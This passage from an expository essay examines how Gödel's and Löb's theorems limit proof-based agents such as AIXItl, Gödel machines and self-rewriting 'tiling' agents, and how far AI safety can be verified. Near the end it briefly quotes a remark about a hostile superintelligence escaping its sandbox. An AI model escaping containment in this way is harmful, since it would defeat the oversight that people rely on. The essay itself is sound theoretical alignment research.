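To prove that the repaired p\* never overrates itself, T has to prove that every candidate that passed the setup phase satisfies the no-drop condition. This requires T to prove that if it has a proof that a program satisfies the condition, then the program does satisfy it. For proofs of unlimited length, this would be a reflection principle, and Löb's theorem would rule out proving it.

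p\* reads only the finitely many strings of l_P bits. For each of them, T can prove that if the string is a proof, its conclusion is true. Together with the argument that p\* inherits the condition from its candidates, this gives a proof of VA(p\*) in T. Gödel's theorem does not rule out this proof, but the proof is too long to qualify p\* as a candidate. With l_P = 1000, it has to cover more than 10^301 strings, while a candidate's proof is limited to 1000 bits.

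T might have a much shorter proof of VA(p\*). Friedman's and Pudlák's results on bounded consistency suggest how short it could be, because VA(p\*) implies that T has no short proof of a contradiction. Suppose T had such a proof, slightly shorter than l_P. A few more lines would turn it into a proof in T that some program satisfies the no-drop condition, even though the program always claims more reward than any environment could give. This program would pass the setup phase, p\* would copy its claim, and VA(p\*) would be false. So VA(p\*) implies Con(T, n) for some n just below l_P, and T has a short proof of this implication.

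Friedman's lower bound then implies that a proof of VA(p\*) has at least about l_P^ε symbols for some small ε. In systems with a rule for naming objects, the bound rises to a constant times l_P/(log l_P)², which is roughly 2,500 times the constant when l_P is one million. Unless the constant is large, both bounds are far below l_P, so they do not rule out a proof that fits within l_P.

Pudlák's short proofs of Con(T, n) do not show that T can prove VA(p\*) in l_P bits either. Their length is polynomial in n, or at best a constant times n. They also exclude only contradictions, whereas p\* needs the truth of every no-drop condition that T proves. His method should extend to these conditions, since they all have the same logical form and one truth formula can therefore cover them. But a proof of length l_P², or even 50 × l_P, would still be too long. The known bounds therefore leave open whether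 a short enough proof exists. The answer may depend on T and on how its proofs are written.

Adding VA(p\*) to T as an axiom would shorten the proof to one line. This is harmless if p\* continues to search for proofs in the old T, but an agent that searches for proofs in the new system is a different agent, and the axiom does not cover it. We could instead write the axiom about the agent that searches the new system, including the axiom itself. For large l_P that system is inconsistent, by the argument behind Friedman's lower bound, because the axiom would allow a very short proof of a sentence that amounts to "I have no short proof".

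### The Gödel machine is always part of its own comparison

Schmidhuber's theorem compares running a rewrite with continuing to search, so the machine is always one side of the comparison.

In proving the theorem, Schmidhuber infers from T's proof of a target theorem that the target theorem is true. This is a case of the reflection principle, and T cannot make this inference in general. For example, a rewrite might erase the problem solver and leave the machine idle for the rest of its life. In any ordinary environment, T can prove that this is worse than carrying on, so it refutes the target theorem for this rewrite. As with 1 + 1 = 3, a proof in T of the reflection principle for a sentence that T refutes would amount to a proof of Con(T). So if T is consistent, it cannot prove Schmidhuber's theorem for any rewrite that it can prove harmful. Schmidhuber's proof therefore has to assume, from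 outside T, that T is sound about target theorems.

A machine with a limited lifetime would need only a weaker result. In a life of N steps it can write only proofs of up to N symbols, and a proof in T can check all of these for each possible sequence of observations. T can therefore prove that the machine will never act on a false target theorem, as long as no rewrite changes the axioms. However, this case-by-case proof would contain every proof the machine could write, so the machine would not live long enough to write it. Whether a shorter proof fits into N steps is the same kind of question as whether T can prove VA(p\*) in l_P bits. The machine would need such a result whenever a target theorem depends on rewrites it would make later.

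### What being outside the class costs

An agent can be outside a class without anything in the class being better. The theorem about AIXItl guarantees that no candidate claims more than p\* in any cycle, whether or not p\* is itself a candidate. If it were one, the theorem would add only that p\* claims at least as much as itself. Similarly, M comes close to the speed of every program that T can prove equivalent to p0, although T cannot prove that M is equivalent to p0.

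The theorems do not compare these agents with others that use as much computation. With l = 100 and t equal to one million, p\* uses on the order of 10^36 steps per cycle, but the theorem compares it only with programs that use at most one million. The theorem therefore does not show that p\* is a good use of a computer that can perform 10^36 steps per cycle, and a different program using the same number of steps might earn far more. Calling p\* the best agent for a given amount of computing is misleading, since it needs about 2^l times as much as the agents it is proved to match or beat.

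The class that Hsearch is proved to match or beat excludes programs whose correctness depends on the consistency of T, including M itself. Such programs may be fast and correct on every input, but M never runs them because T has no proof of their correctness.

### A ladder of larger agents

A larger agent of the same type can cover a smaller one. Let P₁ be the repaired p\* with bounds l = 100, t = one million and l_P = 1000, and let P₂ be the same algorithm with larger bounds. P₂ covers P₁ if P₁ meets all three of its conditions:

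- The length bound of P₂ must be at least the length of P₁. The bounds of P₁ add only a few dozen bits to the fixed part of the code, so this is cheap.
- The time bound must be at least 10^36 steps or so. If P₁ goes through its setup phase during the first cycle, the bound has to be about 10^307.
- The proof bound must be large enough for a proof that P₁ satisfies the no-drop condition. Going through all the strings of 1000 bits takes at least 10^304 bits, and a cleverer proof may take far fewer.

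By Hutter's theorem, P₂ then claims at least as much reward as P₁ in every cycle and for every history. If T is sound, P₂'s expected reward is at least what it claims. P₃ can cover P₂ in the same way, and so on. No agent in the series covers itself, because each needs more time per cycle than it allows its candidates. The series also has no top agent, and the computation required soon becomes infeasible. If P₂ relied on the 10^304-bit proof, its setup phase would have to check 2^(10^304) strings.

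All these agents can use the same T, because each reads proofs only up to a fixed length, and T can verify the necessary facts about those proofs. M has no such limit, so a series of Hsearch programs, each covering the one before, needs stronger and stronger systems. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom Con(T), and let M₁ be the Hsearch program that looks for proofs in T₁. If T proves that p0 always halts, then T₁ proves that M is equivalent to p0, so M belongs to the class that M₁ covers. But T₁ does not prove Con(T₁), so M₁ is outside its own class. The next program needs Con(T₁) as an axiom. Anyone who believes that T is sound has reason to accept each of these axioms, but each program in the series depends on one more of them.

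An agent that uses T may be unable to cover one that uses T₁ when both have bounds on the length of proofs. VA for the agent that uses T₁ implies that T₁ has no contradiction shorter than about l_P. If Pudlák's conjecture about stronger systems is true, the shortest proofs of such statements in T outgrow every polynomial in l_P, so the proof bound of the agent that uses T would have to as well. The necessary proof may not exist at all, because T₁ can prove no-drop conditions that T cannot confirm.

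How long PA's proofs of a stronger system's bounded consistency must be depends on how much stronger that system is. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for one stronger system, which consists of PA plus a weakened consistency statement due to Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. PA cannot prove this weakened statement either.

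## Where proven and actual optimality come apart

An agent that acts only on proofs may pass over a good program because T has no proof about it, or none short enough to find. The agent may also act on a valid proof and choose badly, even if T is sound.

### Truthful programs without a proof

Hutter lists among the limitations of AIXItl that VA(p) may be true of an efficient program p but have no proof in T, or only one longer than l_P. Programs of both kinds are easy to construct. Suppose T proves VA(r) for some program r, and p copies r in every cycle unless the cycle's number codes a proof of ⊥ in T, in which case p claims more reward than any environment could give. If T is consistent, this never happens, so p behaves exactly like r and VA(p) is true. But T can prove that VA(p) implies Con(T), since VA(p) is true only if no cycle number codes a proof of ⊥. A consistent T therefore does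 not prove VA(p).

We can construct a program whose proof exists but is too long by limiting the exception to proofs of ⊥ with at most n symbols. VA(p) then implies Con(T, n), so by Friedman's lower bound the shortest proof of VA(p) has at least about n^ε symbols. Writing n into the program takes only about log n bits. So for every bound l_P there is a truthful program p, only slightly longer than r, for which the shortest proof of VA(p) is longer than l_P.

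AIXItl loses nothing by ignoring these programs, because r does the same things and has a proof. Provable claims can come as close as we like to the highest value any policy could have, so missing proofs do not limit what AIXItl can claim as its bounds grow. But for any given bounds, missing proofs may make AIXItl perform much worse if the fast programs have no proofs and the programs with proofs are slow. Hutter's other worry, that good actions may be slow to justify, also concerns time. A strong chess program can pick a good move in a second, but working out a guaranteed minimum for its expected reward may take far longer.

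The Gödel machine has a similar weakness. Schmidhuber concedes that even with unlimited computing resources, it must ignore improvements that its axioms are too weak to justify. A realistic machine also misses improvements that it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory. People do a lot without such proofs, although Schmidhuber thinks they cannot do much, which is why these limits do not trouble him. An engineer who trusts T has good reason to replace a slow p0 with Hutter's program M, even though T cannot prove M correct, and engineers adopt most software based on tests. A Gödel machine can use test results only if its axioms specify how those results bear on utility.

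### Problems with no fastest program

Hsearch can miss programs that are faster than M by an arbitrarily large margin. Blum's speed-up theorem (1967) states that for any computable standard of improvement, there is a function with yes-or-no answers for which every program can be replaced by another that meets the standard on all but finitely many inputs. If the standard is exponential and a program takes 2^s steps on an input, the faster program takes at most s steps, outside the exceptions, and can itself be replaced by one that is exponentially faster again. On any single input, this must stop after a few rounds because every program takes at least one step. This is consistent with the theorem because each faster program can have its own finite set of exceptions.

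One way to define such a function starts with a list of all programs. For each input x, we search the first x programs for one that would answer x within a certain time limit and that we have not already ruled out. We rule out the first such program by giving the function a different answer to x. Earlier programs in the list get longer time limits, so checking them takes more work. But each program needs to be ruled out only once, so a faster program for the function can store what happens to the first k programs in a finite table and skip those checks. A larger k gives a faster program. No algorithm can produce the correct table for every k, because we cannot tell in general whether a program that has not yet been ruled out will be later.

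Blum's theorem and Hutter's together imply that M can be exponentially slower than a correct program it ignores for lack of a proof. Assume that T is consistent and that p0 computes a function of Blum's exponential kind, so M computes it too. By Blum's theorem, some correct program q is exponentially faster than M on all but finitely many inputs. If T could prove that q is equivalent to p0, then by Hutter's theorem M would take at most a constant multiple of q's running time, plus another constant. But M exceeds that bound once q's running time is large enough, so T cannot prove the equivalence. We could add the equivalence to T as an axiom and get a faster version of M, but Blum's theorem would apply to that version too.

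The functions in Blum's theorem are artificial. Hutter considers the restriction to provable programs rather weak in practice for well-specified problems, because people who invent an algorithm usually also prove that it works.

### Predictors too powerful to verify

M still answers Blum's problems correctly, though more slowly than q. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) describes an ability that T cannot prove any program has, no matter how slow the program is.

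A predictor reads the beginning of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is n-powerful if it learns every sequence of complexity n or less.

Such predictors exist for every n. Legg constructs one by storing h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough digits. It then copies the next digit from the first one whose output agrees with the sequence so far. The whole predictor is only slightly longer than n bits, although no algorithm can compute h for every n.

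An n-powerful predictor also cannot be much shorter than n bits. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it, prints the opposite of its guess, and repeats this forever. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, but the program that prints the sequence is only a little longer than the predictor.

Let s be a program that searches the proofs in T until it finds one that some program p is n-powerful, and then prints p. s consists of a fixed part and the number n, so its length grows only with log n. Suppose s finds a proof and p really is n-powerful. Then "run s, and use the program it prints" is an n-powerful predictor that is far shorter than n bits when n is large, which is impossible. So beyond some value of n, T cannot prove that any program is n-powerful. Legg estimates that this value is on the order of 1000 for reasonable choices of formal system and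 programming language.

Legg assumes only that T is consistent, but this argument needs T to be sound, because it takes the proven statement about p to be true. We can repair the argument if T contains PA. T can then represent the run of s and prove that s prints p. It can also prove that the sequence made of the opposites of p's guesses has a program shorter than n bits, and that p gets every digit of it wrong. T would therefore prove both that p is n-powerful and that it is not, which contradicts its consistency, so the weaker assumption is enough.

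Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring reward. He concludes that we cannot use mathematics to discover extremely powerful agents. This conclusion does not quite fit AIXItl, because AIXItl needs a proof only that a program never overestimates its own performance, not that the program is powerful. It could therefore follow a very powerful program even if T cannot prove how powerful the program is.

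The limit also matters little in practice. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Only sequences that take longer to compute require a complex predictor.

### Computable variants of AIXI without proofs

An agent can avoid the problem of missing proofs by not using proofs. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes a family of agents called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). Like AIXI, they calculate the value of each action directly as a weighted sum over environment programs, but their programs come from a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus whose rules exclude infinite loops.

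Environment programs can have any length, so the sum has infinitely many terms. The programs' weights shrink quickly enough for the agent to calculate the sum digit by digit and stop once it can tell which action is best. If two actions had exactly the same value, it would never stop. Katayama therefore changes the weights by tiny random amounts, which rules out such ties with probability 1.

These agents do not search for proofs, because the language guarantees that every environment program finishes. Somebody must have proved this beforehand. The class of environments includes everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do within a fixed time limit. It is still smaller than AIXI's class, because no such language can express every program that always finishes.

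Katayama's comparison with AIXItl is mistaken, however, because he assumes that AIXItl limits the environment programs, a design Hutter rejected, when it actually limits the candidate policies. His theorems therefore show that UCAI can model more environments than the rejected design, but not that it would earn more reward than AIXItl. They also set no limit on UCAI's computing time per cycle.

### Why undecidability is a different limit

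Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are often easy to check.

VA(p) depends only on the outputs of p, so no algorithm can sort all programs into those that overrate themselves and those that do not. But AIXItl only needs to find some truthful programs, and it can leave out any program it has not proven truthful.

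Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not show that any particular program is hard to judge. For each program, either the trivial algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Gödel's second theorem, by contrast, identifies a particular sentence, Con(T), that a consistent T cannot prove. A stronger system can prove that sentence, whereas Rice's theorem still applies when the formal system changes.

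The two limits are connected. If T were sound and proved either VA(p) or its negation for every program p, searching through T's proofs would decide VA(p) for all programs, which Rice's theorem rules out. So if T is sound, there is some p for which it proves neither. But this argument does not show that T's own soundness is unprovable in T.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint from June 2026, uses both limits to argue that nobody can verify the safety of AI systems that rewrite themselves. It represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into a successor. Its main theorem on self-modification is that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem,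 because under those conditions the answer depends only on what the original program computes. A theorem about AI systems that supervise other AI systems rests on this one. Gödel's theorem appears only in the part about systems that do not change, where it shows that some true statements about safety have no proof. The theorems about self-modification do not use Löb's theorem or the unprovability of Con(T).

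Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. An example in the preprint contradicts this. There, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the successor never halts on any input except possibly 0. The successor is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can decide whether the original program is safe. The conclusion does hold for some other rules, such as one where the successor begins by searching for an input on which the original program prints 0. No algorithm can decide in general whether that search will end, even if the original program always halts.

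The preprint's larger conclusion, that a lasting guarantee of safety is possible only once a system stops changing what it computes, is also too strong. Suppose a program returns its input x, its successor returns 2x, the next returns 3x, and so on. PA can prove by induction that every program in the series halts on every input, although no two compute the same function. (The rule can meet the preprint's conditions if it also turns every program that does not return 0 on input 0 into one that never halts.) Similarly, Rice's theorem does not prevent a machine that chooses its own rewrites from making only those it can prove safe.

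Another theorem in the preprint is about verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A program can behave well on all of those inputs and badly on others. But the theorem applies only to verifiers that rely on observation. Someone who reads the code of a program that ignores its input and prints 0 can prove, without running it, that it prints 0 for every input.

### A valid proof that leads to the wrong choice

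*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a case where a sound T has a proof that misleads the agent. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. T can describe both the agent's program and its surroundings. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent searches through all proofs up to some large length for one that ends in a statement of the form

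"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

One would expect the search to fail, since taking $10 brings $10. But let φ be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", and consider the following argument:

1. Suppose T has a proof of φ that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent then finds this proof, or another of the same form, and takes $5.
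3. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of φ true.
4. The second half of φ is also true, because A = 10 is false, and in logic a conditional with a false first half is true whatever its second half is.
5. So if T has such a proof of φ, then φ is true.

T can carry out this argument because it can describe the agent's program. T therefore proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ. The agent finds the proof and takes $5. Because the agent's search has a length limit, this requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the limit has to be large enough. More search time doesn't help, since the agent goes wrong precisely when it can search for long enough.

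T has not proved anything false. The statements "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both true because the agent does not take $10. The agent's mistake is to treat such a conditional as a prediction of what would happen if it took $10. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not solve this by itself, because an agent that is certain it will not take $10 has to divide by zero to calculate its expected reward conditional on taking it.

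### Proposed repairs and their costs

The agent could search for any proof about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the action that the first proof it finds shows to be better. This works in the simple case, because T has a very short proof that taking $5 brings $5 and taking $10 brings $10. But misleading proofs can also be short, and if we replace the surroundings with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the proof of the actual payoffs gets longer while the misleading one hardly does. The agent may then find the misleading proof first.

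Another proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its situation or its hardware. But if it is 95% sure that it faces the choice between $5 and $10, the misleading argument can still work within that 95%. Uncertainty about hardware can also create new mistakes. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

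The agent could also try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This prevents it from being certain of its own choice, but it sometimes deliberately takes a worse action. It can also learn the wrong lesson. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would not hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. The result of a random theft is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should steal regularly.

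A similar repair works without randomness. Before its usual search, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If T is consistent, no such proof exists within the search limit, because T would also prove that the agent does take the action. This also excludes the misleading proof of φ. Taking $10 brings $10, so a proof that it brings $0 can be extended in a few lines to a proof that the agent will not take $10. If the first search allows slightly longer proofs than the second, it would find this extended proof, and the agent would take $10. So if T is consistent, the second search finds no misleading proof, and the agent takes $10 by default. The drawback is that the agent must be prepared to take any action on its list, however harmful, if it finds a proof that it will not, which is safe only if T is consistent, and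 T cannot prove its own consistency.

Someone outside the problem can choose easily by imagining different agents in the same situation and comparing how much money each gets. AIXItl compares its candidates in this way, because V(p | h) is the reward that p would collect in environment programs that are separate from the agent. This comparison requires a clear boundary between agent and environment, which is hard to draw when the environment contains copies of the agent or accurate predictions of what it will do. The Gödel machine has no such boundary, because its axioms describe its own software. Its safety from misleading proofs depends on how those axioms define the utility of a switch it never makes.

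## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does

A program that rewrites itself hands control to a new version, whose later choices may depend on proofs that neither version has found yet. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that an agent that acts only on proofs in T cannot justify handing over control in the obvious way, even if the new version is an exact copy of the old one. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. According to the forum post that announced their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they were looking for "tiling" agents. Such an agent approves building very similar agents with the same goals, and these approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

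The post also explains why anyone would demand proofs here. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the program's goals. The chance that at least one rewrite ruins them is 63% after 1,000 rewrites and nearly 100% after 10,000. With proofs, the risk does not build up this way, because the ten-thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first if the axioms are true and the machine checks proofs correctly.

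### A suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares work out the obstacle for an agent that makes one observation o and then takes one action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o, a number between 0 and 1. The agent never has to calculate this number, but T's language must be able to define it, so they use standard set theory for T. The agent has three parts:

- The fallback policy gives a default action, fb(o), for every observation. It can be as modest as doing nothing.
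- The suggester is a clever program that nobody fully trusts. It can offer an action a together with a proof in T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).
- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. Otherwise it takes fb(o).

The designers can argue that this agent never does worse than its fallback policy. Whatever it observes, it either takes the fallback action or has a valid proof that its action is at least as good. Since T is sound, the proof's conclusion is true. The argument does not depend on how the suggester works, because the verifier rejects any suggestion without a valid proof.

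An action in this model can include a rewrite. Suppose that a leaves the agent with a new version of its software, which will make an observation o′ and has its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy fb′. Let EU′ be expected utility at that later point, and let new(o′) be the action that the new version will take. The old verifier will accept a if T proves the following three statements:

1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, new(o′)) over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities. (The full version adds a term for the possibility that something interferes with the machine, so that it no longer observes and acts as designed.)
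2. If the new version always took its fallback action, this average would be at least EU(o, fb(o)).
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, new(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)).

Statements 1 and 2 are about the world, and we can assume that T proves them. Statement 3 is what the designers argued about the original agent, so the agent should be able to repeat their argument in T:

- For every o′, either the new version takes fb′(o′), or it has a valid proof in T that new(o′) is at least as good. T can prove this from the new version's code.
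- If T proves that an action is at least as good as fb′(o′), then it is at least as good.
- Therefore statement 3 is true.

The middle step is the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a particular action and observation only if T already proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback. But the argument needs the principle for every action and observation, because it must hold whichever action the new version chooses. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as fb′(o′), which would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy.

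If the new version had no suggester and always took its fallback action, statement 3 would be trivial and the agent could approve the rewrite. Adding a suggester and a verifier can only improve the new version if T is sound, but the agent can no longer use this argument to approve a version that has them.

### How much the obstacle rules out

Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that their agent cannot rewrite itself is too strong for the model they describe. There are only finitely many observations, and the suggester always finishes. T can therefore prove statement 3 case by case, by computing what the new version does on each o′ and checking the proof it accepts, if any. But the old version would then have to do all the new version's thinking in advance, so there would be little point in building the new version. Fallenstein and Soares's later report, *Vingean Reflection*, considers how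 an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than it is. Such an agent needs an argument that does not work through each of its successor's decisions.

Even the case-by-case method fails when the search for proofs has no limit. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes an endless series of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. A sensible series would continue forever. Each agent goes through a list of actions paired with possible payoffs, from the highest payoff to the lowest, and takes the first action that PA proves is worth at least the listed payoff.

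Suppose the first entry on the next agent's list pairs exploding with some high payoff. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including that exploding has that payoff, and the next agent would explode. So if PA proved that the next agent will not explode, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The present agent therefore cannot prove that continuing is worth more than handing over to an agent that explodes. These agents are idealised, since no program can determine for every sentence whether PA proves it.

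The obstacle to a general argument remains even when proofs are limited in length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to such proofs. Roughly, suppose T proves, for all numbers k at once, that if a statement p(k) has a proof within a certain length, then p(k) is true. If the permitted length grows fast enough with k, T proves p(k) for every large enough k. T can still prove the reflection principle for any single limit by checking every string up to that length, as it can for AIXItl, but in general it cannot prove the principle for all limits with one argument.

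### What a Gödel machine would have to prove

A Gödel machine is almost a suggester-verifier agent, except that its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Its target theorem compares the value of switching to new software with the value of keeping the present software, and both values can depend on proofs the machine has not found yet.

If the new software also searches for proofs in T, the machine has to show that these proofs will not lead to a harmful rewrite. This is difficult even for Schmidhuber's example of a small improvement, a faster proof searcher. Suppose the new searcher finds the same proofs in the same order, but in half the time. If T had a proof of a false target theorem, the faster machine would find it and carry out the harmful rewrite sooner, and might end up worse off. The machine cannot rule this out in T in general, so it needs more than the increase in speed to prove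 that the change is worthwhile.

To prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on, the agent also needs an upper limit on what its present software would achieve. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a proof in T cannot assume T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, the present software might find a proof that uses the contradiction and happens to recommend the best possible rewrite. They conclude that T cannot prove any action to be strictly better than carrying on.

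Schmidhuber's example of an environment that rewards lever presses shows that this is also too sweeping. Suppose each press earns 1, the machine can press once per step, and T can prove, by simulating the present software, that the software will not press the lever during the next 100 steps. Suppose also that switching to a program that only presses the lever takes 10 steps. The present software will lose at least 100 rewards, whatever proofs it finds later, while switching loses only 10. T can therefore prove the target theorem without assuming anything about its own consistency.

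The example works because the new program does not act on proofs and already acts optimally. In an environment where the machine should keep looking for improvements, it has to compare two programs that both rely on future proofs. Fallenstein and Soares mention that a Gödel machine could limit itself to successors that use weaker systems, but consider this undesirable.

### Four cases of blocked trust

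Similar problems arise when an agent only wants to perform a single action. Weaver imagines a machine that reasons in T and may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. He describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, where the machine has proved something that ought to be enough for anyone who trusts T, but has not proved A itself. In the examples below, A is "the bridge will hold" or, in the third row, "the valve will stay shut in every second".

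| Weaver's name | What the machine knows | Example | Does it help to accept □A as a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | □A, from an assistant | An assistant that uses T reports that it has proved the bridge will hold, but does not send the proof | Yes |
| Reflective trust | □A, from its own reasoning | A one-page argument shows that T has a proof that the bridge will hold, but the proof has 10^100 lines | Yes |
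| Reflectively coherent trust | For every n, □A(n) | T proves that, for each n, it has a proof that the valve will stay shut in second n | No |
| Disjunctive trust | A or □A | T proves "the bridge will hold, or T has a proof that it will" | No |

If an assistant has a proof, the machine can obtain it and check every line. This may be tedious, since the machine has already established that the check will succeed, and if the proof has 10^100 lines, the machine could never finish. The designers can solve both problems by programming the machine to treat □A as permission for whatever A permits, so that it can act without the proof.

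This extra permission is safe only if T proves A whenever it proves □A. Let T again be PA with the false axiom "not Con(PA)". T is consistent, but it proves that PA has a proof of a contradiction and therefore proves □A for every A. A machine that used T and treated a proof of □A as permission would be permitted to do anything.

Accepting □A does not help with the other two cases. We can see why by taking A to be Con(T), the statement that no number codes a proof of ⊥. For a machine with permission to act once it has established Con(T), both kinds of evidence are easy to obtain:

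- T proves that, for each n, it has a proof that n does not code a proof of ⊥. This is the instance-by-instance result, from which T cannot derive Con(T).
- T proves "Con(T) or □Con(T)". If Con(T) is false, T proves everything, including Con(T).

A sound T does not prove Con(T). It does not prove □Con(T) either, because □Con(T) would then be true, which means T would prove Con(T). For the same reason, accepting □□A, □□□A and so on as grounds for acting does not help.

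Weaver's point is that someone who already trusts T can go from "T has a proof of A" to A, whereas the machine cannot.

Weaver also considers ignoring □, so that a sentence permits an action if it would do so with every □ deleted. This fails because deleting □ can turn a theorem into a falsehood. By Gödel's second theorem, PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves ⊥". Without the references to provability, this becomes "if Con(PA), then ⊥", which means that PA is inconsistent.

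### The procrastination paradox

T would be inconsistent if it had its own soundness as an axiom, so the agent cannot be given the missing step by letting T assume that its own proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent that makes this assumption can go wrong through reasoning that looks sensible.

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces exactly the same choice the next day. Its fallback action is to press the button, and it does nothing only if it finds a proof in T that the button will get pressed anyway. If T includes the reflection principle for its own proofs, the agent can reason as follows:

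1. Suppose I do nothing today.
2. Tomorrow I will either press the button or do nothing.
3. If I press it, the button gets pressed.
4. If I do nothing, I will have found a proof in T that the button will get pressed anyway. Whatever T proves is true, so the button gets pressed.
5. So the button gets pressed even if I do nothing today.

The agent therefore does nothing. It finds the same proof every day, so it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares credit to a 2013 report by Yudkowsky.

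An agent with a sound T presses the button on the first day. If it had a proof that the button would get pressed anyway, it would do nothing, and since every day is the same, it would do nothing forever. The button would then never get pressed, making the proof's conclusion false, so a sound T has no such proof. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how ordinary set theory avoids the paradox. Without the reflection principle, the agent cannot approve harmless rewrites, but it also cannot derive line 4.

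They think the problem extends beyond formal proofs, because the reasoning in the five lines needs only enough trust in the agent's later conclusions. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same problem. However, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle itself does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

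The paradox depends on the lack of a deadline. If the button stops working after day 100, an agent that has not yet pressed it will do so on day 100, because it cannot prove that a later press will work. A proof on day 99 that the button will be pressed the next day is therefore correct, and waiting does no harm. Without a deadline, each day's proof relies on the next day's, and the agent never reaches a day when it has to press the button.

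The argument also fails if pressing the button tomorrow is worth a little less than pressing it today, because line 3 then no longer shows that waiting is as good as pressing now. In a discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant thought that an agent could probably be proved optimal if events in the distant future made little difference to its utility, but was undecided about whether we would want this. It would mean that, for some length of time t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts for t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. Discounting the future does not help if T contains its own reflection principle, because T then proves every sentence, including that waiting is better.

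### Keeping the verifier fixed

A real machine might never need to approve a new verifier, because it could permanently keep the original one and check each proof as it arrives. One commenter on the announcement of the tiling paper proposed an AI that can change its database of beliefs but not its thinking and decision procedures. Weaver similarly suggests that an agent that wants to delegate could let the second agent prove theorems but not act. The first agent then has to accept only particular results, as with the assistant's proof, rather than approve in advance every decision the second agent might make. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from changes.

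Yudkowsky accepted part of this idea in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that a proof's source does not matter unless it is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox and destroy the rest of the system.

A fixed verifier does not solve the whole problem, because an agent that keeps its code still has to reason about its future decisions. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged is one choice of successor. Suppose a robot can spend its money on a workshop that is worth the price only if the robot uses it well next year. T may be able to prove that the purchase pays off if the robot follows a certain plan. But next year the robot will depart from the plan whenever it finds a proof that doing so is at least as good. To show that the purchase pays off, the robot has to prove that these departures will do no harm,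 which is statement 3 again. It could commit itself to the plan, but then it could not use any improvements it discovers later.

The designers can get around this by changing what the agent has to prove. The agent always has a current plan, and it may take an action and adopt a new plan if T proves that the action followed by the new plan is at least as good as the current plan. The new plan is fixed in the proof, so the agent does not have to reason about what it might prove later. If T is sound, the expected value of the current plan never falls when the agent changes plans. If there is also a last step, the designers can show that the agent does at least as well, in expectation, as its original plan. The no-drop condition protects p\* in a similar way. Here the designers rely on the soundness of T, but the agent does not have to prove it.

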